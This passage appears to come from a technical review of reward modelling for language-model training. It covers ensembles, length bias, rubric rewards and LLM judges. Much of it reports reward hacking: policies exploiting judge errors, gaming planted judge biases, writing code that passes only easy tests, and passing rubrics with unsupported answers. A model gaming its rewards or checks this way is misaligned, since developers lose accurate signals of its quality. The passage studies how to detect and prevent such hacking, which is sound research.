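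Comparing the scores of several reward models provably can't reveal an error they all share. If every model overrates an answer by 2 points, the scores are the same as accurate scores for an answer that is 2 points better. Agreement between the models is therefore weak evidence that they are right, and finding a shared error requires outside evidence, such as a fact check.

Afrin and Shihab compared ways of combining scores by having a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 maths test problems and five models score them. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems. Ranking answers by their lowest score and penalising disagreement between the models each reached 10.8%, a difference of one problem. Perfect selection would have reached 36.7%. Averaging beat a typical single model by only 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval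 from 0.3 to 5.8. The language model rarely solved these problems, so the test provides little evidence about easier ones.

According to Afrin and Shihab, Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that combining reward models helps more when the models differ before fine-tuning than when differences are introduced only during it. Even then, all the models shared some failures that a policy could exploit. This fits the later finding that reward models inherit values from their base models.

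Ramé and colleagues' WARM (2024) averages the weights of several reward models into one network, so scoring an answer takes less compute than with an ensemble and no more than with a single model. But the models need the same architecture and, in practice, the same pretrained starting point, so they can't have the differences in pretraining that Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful.

Ensembles don't reliably improve ordinary accuracy either. When Duan and colleagues built them from small Gemma models, RewardBench accuracy ranged from 1.2 points below that of a single reward model to 2.1 points above it.

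### Removing spurious features

If developers know which feature misleads a reward model, they can target it. ODIN, a method from 2024, trains two scores on the same network, one that tracks length and one trained not to, and discards the first before training the policy. This avoids discarding training data, an approach that left Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT reward model barely better than guessing. But Duan and colleagues argue that methods aimed at one known bias usually generalise poorly to others.

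Duan and colleagues therefore tried to suppress spurious features without having to identify them. Their reward model still ends in a weighted sum of internal features, but it allows no negative features or weights, and training pushes most of them towards zero. It also represents each one by a range of possible values instead of a single number. They hoped that only features with broad support in the data would keep a substantial weight.

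In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, this repair cut the correlation between score and length from 0.49 to 0.12 on RM-Bench comparisons where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. But accuracy on those comparisons rose only from 33.6% to about 36%, an estimate based on the model's other published averages. When the right answer had the more elaborate style, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.9%. The gap widened from 43 to about 47 points, so style still heavily influenced the model even though its scores depended less on length.

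The evidence from policy training is mixed too. Duan and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter version raised two policies' average scores on eight tests by 12.2 and 6.6 points. However, the averages they give for the starting policies don't match the individual results, which show much smaller gains:

| Policy | Average before training | Average after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.5 | 75.0 |
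| OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT | 62.1 | 62.3 |

Most of the first policy's improvement came from two tests, and its average on the other six rose by only 0.6 points. For the second policy, four of the five competing methods in the paper did better.

Another approach is to keep several scores and check whether one is dominating. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) used a reward model that compares answers along three learned dimensions. Their algorithm rescales the dimensions before adding them, so that none dominates just because its numbers are larger. It also tracks how much of the variation between answers comes from each dimension. If these shares move too far from their starting values, the algorithm reduces the weight of the dominant dimension and strengthens the KL penalty.

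The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the three-dimensional reward model and compared its answers with GPT-4-turbo's. After a correction for length, it won 56.5% of comparisons, against 41.9% for a policy trained with an ordinary reward model on the same preference data. Its answers were also about 15% shorter. Two other training methods did worse with the three-dimensional reward model than with the ordinary one, so the benefit seems to come from keeping the dimensions separate during training.

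These results would be more convincing with a different judge, since GPT-4-turbo compared the policy's answers with its own. The monitor will also miss an answer that raises all three scores in proportion without being better.

### Limiting the optimisation

When developers can't remove a reward model's faults, they can try to stop the policy from exploiting them. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect on gold reward as early stopping. Both require knowing roughly where true quality peaks, which the proxy reward doesn't show.

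Raters can look for the peak by comparing answers from different points in training, but small declines are hard to detect. If the later policy wins 48% of comparisons, raters need about 2,400 comparisons to bring the 95% margin of error down to 2 points, the difference from an even split. At 45%, they need about 400. Raters would catch a collapse quickly but might miss a slow decline for most of a training run.

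Capping the reward limits how much a policy can gain from any single error. In the example of the odd phrase, suppose the cap reduces its 10-point advantage to 2 points. At $\beta = 1$, the phrase then appears in 0.07% of answers instead of 69%. But because the advantage is only five times smaller, lowering $\beta$ to 0.2 brings the phrase back to 69%. Capping works well against rare, enormous errors but does little about a mild preference for padding.

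Checking a few answers during training, as in the audit experiment above, limits the damage and also adds better information. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) uses such information without training the policy. Its method samples up to 200 answers, scores each with several models and chooses one using a weighted sum of the scores. It sets the weights using 200 example questions with known answers, so unreliable models usually count for less.

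In a simulation with multiple-choice science questions, the method gave negative weights to reward models that were right less than about 40% of the time, because their choices helped to identify wrong answers.

On school maths problems, the researchers combined four language models, using the probability that each assigned to an answer as its score. The table shows the share of problems solved, averaged over different numbers of samples:

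| Model writing the answers | Single answer | Best uncalibrated best-of-n method | Calibrated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Calibration added 1.4 to 3.4 points for the three weaker models and nothing for the strongest. Most of the improvement over a single answer came from best-of-n sampling itself. Wang and colleagues also show that adding models with correlated errors eventually stops helping, even with the best weights.

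Calibration takes little human effort for maths because a program can check every sample against one known answer per question. For open-ended questions, people would have to grade the samples. Grading 200 answers to each of 200 prompts would take 40,000 judgements, although a developer could use fewer samples.

### Which improvements did people confirm?

The evidence for repeated collection comes from a gold reward model. The ensemble and calibration results on maths rely on known answers. Language models judged the policies trained with noise-tolerant and three-dimensional rewards, and people checked parts of the work on curated data and on the non-negative reward model.

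Liu and colleagues asked people to judge samples from the automatic stage of their data curation. These judges agreed with 86% of the labels that the process had kept and 92% of those it had reversed. When two of the team's earlier reward models did the filtering together, the judges agreed with 71% and 60%. The new 8-billion-parameter Llama-based reward model also matched people's choices on 81.2% of an internal test set, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. These results are good evidence that the labels and scores improved, but the evidence that the policies improved still comes from automatic benchmarks.

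Duan and colleagues had two experts compare 50 pairs of answers from the trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and its starting version. One expert preferred the trained version 26 times and the starting version 21 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other preferred the trained version 25 times and the starting version 10 times. Even a clear preference for the trained version would not have shown that the repair was responsible, because training with an ordinary reward model might have improved the policy just as much. To test that, people would have to compare two policies that differ only in the reward model used to train them.

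## Do written criteria and AI judges avoid these limits?

The repairs above keep the basic design, in which people choose between answers and a network learns to predict their choices. Developers can also replace part of that design. A language model can make the choices, a reward model can reason in writing before it gives a verdict, an LLM judge can check answers against written criteria, and a program can test whether a solution is correct.

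### AI labels and reward models that reason

The smallest change is to use AI-labelled preferences, where a language model chooses between two answers in place of a human rater, as GPT-4 did in UltraFeedback. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes having the model vote on answers to open-ended questions and using the result as feedback for that same model. Taking the majority of six votes raised the model's accuracy on RewardBench from 87.0% to 89.6%. As with human raters, a majority vote can't correct a bias that every vote shares.

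An ordinary reward model returns a number without an explanation. A reasoning reward model, also called a generative reward model, writes an assessment before giving its verdict. Some can only compare two answers, while those in *R3* (2025) can also score a single answer or give a yes-or-no verdict, using whatever criteria the prompt contains.

Developers can read the assessment, but a correct verdict may still rest on bad reasons. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes a way to check the reasons separately. One model lists up to five points that a good comparison should address. Another checks the reward model's critique against the list without seeing the verdict, and the reward model can then revise its critique and verdict. The judge in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) instead learns to match the median grades of several frontier models, and its training ignores the written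 reasoning.

### Exact checks for maths and code

A program can compare the policy's final answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or run a set of tests on its code. Training on such results is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It avoids raters' preference for long, confident answers because the program checks only the result.

However, a check can only catch errors that it tests for. Wen and colleagues' policies, described earlier, learned to write faulty programs that passed the two easiest tests. A correct final answer also doesn't show that the explanation is sound, and most requests for advice or writing have no answer that a program could check.

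### How a rubric becomes a reward

Rubric rewards extend the idea of a check to open-ended questions. Each prompt comes with a list of criteria, written by experts or by a language model, and an LLM judge decides which ones an answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

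Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Negative weights mark things an answer should avoid, so the answer earns those points when the criterion does not hold.

Suppose a user asks how to remove a tick. The answer explains how to use tweezers and is short, but it also recommends petroleum jelly and says nothing about later symptoms. The weights are invented:

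| Criterion | Weight | Does it hold? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to grip the tick close to the skin with tweezers and pull straight out | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Says to see a doctor about a rash or fever in the following weeks | 3 | No | 0 |
| Uses fewer than 150 words | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Recommends smothering the tick with petroleum jelly | −3 | Yes | 0 |

The answer earns 6 of 12 points, so its reward is 0.5. Dropping the petroleum jelly would raise the reward to 0.75, and adding the advice about symptoms would raise it to 1. If the answer then claimed that every tick bite causes Lyme disease, its reward would still be 1, because no criterion covers that claim.

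*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The judge in *DR Tulu* (2025) can give half credit. *DR Tulu* argues that concrete criteria reduce the effect of a judge's biases and make scores more consistent from one run to the next.

### What developers combine

Developers often combine several kinds of reward. For agents that search the web and write reports, *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives the rubric the largest weight and adds rewards for correct format, good citations and enough searching. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, the judge grades only the vaguer criteria itself and extracts a value for each criterion that can be checked exactly.

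Training also still uses human preferences. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics and rewards it when a rubric ranks the report people preferred above the one they rejected. NVIDIA still trained its Nemotron-Cascade models against a learned reward model, and OpenAI said in 2025 that the reward signals for GPT-4o included users' ratings.

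### A weak judge credits what a panel rejects

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much a rubric reward depends on its judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. They did this once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

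Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They then calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medicine | 39% rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
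| New credits that the panel rejected, science | 63% rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising, while the panel's medical score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36. This pattern resembles the over-optimisation of learned reward models. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same growth in incorrect credits, so the problem isn't limited to small policies.

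The decline also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. It lost about a fifth of its gain, although the paper reports a quarter. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level.

The 65% covers only criteria that the judge credited at one checkpoint and not at the one before, so it doesn't mean that two thirds of all credits were wrong. Once a policy stops improving, there are few real gains to count, so errors make up a larger share of these new credits. Borderline criteria that the judge credits on and off can also be counted repeatedly.

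Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because a credit counts as incorrect only if all three panel members reject it. But the panel also makes mistakes. When compared with medical and science experts' grades of answers from older models, the strong judge and the panel members all scored around 80 out of 100 on a measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. Some of the strong judge's 15% to 21% may therefore be the panel's errors. The weak judge scored about 75, so the two judges differed modestly on ordinary answers, though they differed greatly on answers optimised against the judge.

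Running the panel is expensive, so the researchers looked for a warning sign in the policy. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write them without the rubric. That difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. Changes in the difference closely tracked the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and with the weak judge the difference stopped shrinking in mid-training. The measure would have helped little here, since stopping at the peak of the training reward gave a panel score at most 1.81% below the best in the three medical runs with the weak judge.

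Even the untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical criteria when its prompt included the rubric. Without the rubric, the best score from training with the weak judge was about half that.

### Three ways to misjudge a criterion

Across all four main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues found 53,447 incorrect credits. They had GPT-5.4 describe why the judge had gone wrong in each case and grouped the descriptions into three kinds of error. The examples below apply them to the tick rubric:

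| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The answer mentions gripping the tick but not pulling it straight out |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The answer says to "keep an eye on the bite", and the judge credits the advice about rash and fever |
| Matching the topic instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | The answer says that ticks carry disease, and the judge credits the same advice |

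The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind of error were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements should prevent many errors of the first kind. The other two kinds need a stricter judge or more exact wording. A language model also sorted the descriptions, so the proportions are approximate.

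### Winning on the rubric and losing without it

A judge that applies a rubric perfectly can still reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves something out. To look for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original Qwen model with the version trained on medical prompts under the strong judge. When the three panel models used the rubric, they preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

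| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics suggest a reason. Criteria that require something to appear in the answer carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than every way it could mislead. After training, answers met 42.5% of the first kind of criteria, up from 27.6%, but only 49.6% of the second kind, down from 51.6%. They also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

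But the judges without a rubric still had written instructions to rate conciseness and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. The experiment therefore compares two written standards that treat length very differently, and no people compared the answers. The drop in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, because it appeared in the judgments of all three models.

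The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench, whose criteria give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults. On those prompts, the trained model's overall rating without a rubric was only 0.24 points below the original's. In the four main runs, the overall decline was also smaller with the strong judge than with the weak one, at 0.95 points compared with 2.26 in medicine and 0.31 compared with 1.65 in science. Each setting had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

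### Planting a bias to see when hacking starts

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which of a judge's biases a policy is exploiting, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added a known bias in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a fixed format, blessings or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two tasks, instruction following and medical questions.

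The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. On the medical task, training without a bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

On instruction following, the policy began exploiting certain words at about step 116, the format at about step 301 and self-praise at about step 478. Features that correlated more strongly with good answers in the first 60 steps were exploited earlier. Training probably reinforces such features along with the good answers, which makes the bonus for them easier to find. In the two runs without hacking, the feature may have been too rare for the policy to discover.

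The researchers also built an AI agent to detect when hacking begins, using training logs that contain the step, prompt, answer and score. Planted biases allow them to test such an agent by comparing its estimate with the known start of hacking. Real biases may be harder to detect because they are often subtler than a fixed bonus and several can act at once.

### Changing the criteria at every step

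A fixed rubric gives a policy the same criteria to exploit throughout training. For example, a tidy summary at the top of every answer may satisfy "well organised" whatever the answer contains. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) varied the target by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. All answers to the same prompt were scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stayed comparable.

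They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to separate test questions. These are the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy:

| Test | Criteria ignored | Highest score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
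| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the policy trained with the full rubric lost 21.5 points from its peak, and the one trained on half the criteria lost 16.4. Stopping the full-rubric run at its peak would have given a better policy than either run had by the end. But dropout needs no extra judging, while finding that peak takes a trusted judge such as Sonnet, which costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

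Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being removed, both are removed only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria together, which improved results further. Neither version can penalise a fault that the full rubric doesn't cover.

### Rubrics that reward unsupported answers

When a language model writes the rubric, it can build its own mistakes into the reward. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 169 tasks that ask for a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. In one, the user wants a single percentage for the chance that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents contain no prevention trials. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", treating missing evidence as proof of no effect.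 An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest one scored 36.

The researchers compared rubrics written by eleven models on 150 of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote an answer to exploit each rubric, another model scored the answer, and Opus 5 then checked the answer against a list of permitted and prohibited claims. An exploit succeeded if the answer broke those rules but scored at least as high as an honest one. Exploits succeeded against 8% of the rubrics by Opus 5 and 26% of those by GPT-5.4-mini, with the other models in between.

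Asking for rubrics that reward faithful use of evidence made them somewhat harder to exploit. On 45 especially difficult tasks, the exploit success rate fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5's rubrics and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5's. Rubrics based on the lists of permitted and prohibited claims were never exploited on these tasks, so good criteria can prevent exploitation if their author knows which claims to permit and prohibit.

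The measured success rate depends heavily on which model checks the answers. For the same 45 rubrics and answers, it was 33% with Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacker could read the rubric, which a policy in training normally can't, so the tests show that exploits exist but not how often a policy would find them during training.

Developers can use the same kind of attack to improve rubrics before training. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a bad answer that passes every criterion and another revises the rubric to catch it, for up to seven rounds. This raised the rubrics' average accuracy at picking the better of two answers from 70.1% to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. Reinforcement learning with the revised rubrics also gave the best results in 13 of 15 settings. The rubrics would still contain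 any fault that all the models involved overlook.

### Do LLM judges agree?

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 LLM judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers. Two judges chose the same answer 74.0% of the time, close to the rate for InstructGPT's human raters, though on different material. The judges matched the datasets' own labels only 66.5% of the time on average. Those labels come from people, AI models and benchmark criteria.

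Judges with that accuracy would agree with one another about 55% of the time if their errors were independent and all pairs were equally difficult. They actually agree 74% of the time, which suggests that they often depart from the labels on the same pairs. Some of those labels may be wrong, but adding more judges will probably help less than it would if their errors were independent.

The judges agreed more often on how the answers differed than on which was better. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of narrower questions, such as which answer was more specific. They agreed less often on factual accuracy (64.2%). Seven people who judged 23 selected cases also agreed more often on the narrower questions (92.3%) than on the winner (62.1%).

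Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how judges weigh qualities they assess similarly. When Cao and colleagues kept each judge's verdicts on individual qualities and fitted new weights to the labels, average agreement with the labels rose to 72.0%. Naming the criteria in a prompt doesn't determine how a judge will balance them. In a test with four judges, prompting with a rubric of the six most important qualities worked less well for three of them than fitting weights to the same qualities. For the fourth judge, the two methods worked about equally well.

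LLM judges may also favour their own writing. Qin and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, and a 2026 study of the same bias in rubric-based grading. But when Qin and colleagues tried different checkers on answers written by GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol flagged the most violations, even though it is from the same family. It may be a stricter judge, which could hide some favouritism. Using a judge from a different family reduces the risk.

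### What written criteria make easier

A developer who notices that a model pads its answers can find the written criteria that reward this and rewrite them the same day. Correcting a learned reward model usually takes new comparisons and another round of training. Judging can also be cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a cost of about $12 for 50 training steps on prompts with about seven criteria each. In that run, however, the training score began to fall after the third of five passes through the data.

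Developers can also add simple safeguards to the formula. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), answers longer than 4,096 tokens gradually lose reward, up to 0.5 points at 8,192 tokens. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tells the model that writes the rubrics to avoid criteria that templates, keywords or extra length could satisfy. A policy that writes its own rubric needs further limits because it could choose a few trivial criteria and meet them all, as *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) notes.

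Someone still has to set the weights, and people who want different things from an answer will choose different weights. In the tick rubric, a worried parent might give the advice about symptoms 5 points, and an experienced hiker might give it none. When the weights are written down, people can see and dispute that choice, whereas in a learned reward model it depends on which raters happened to make the comparisons.
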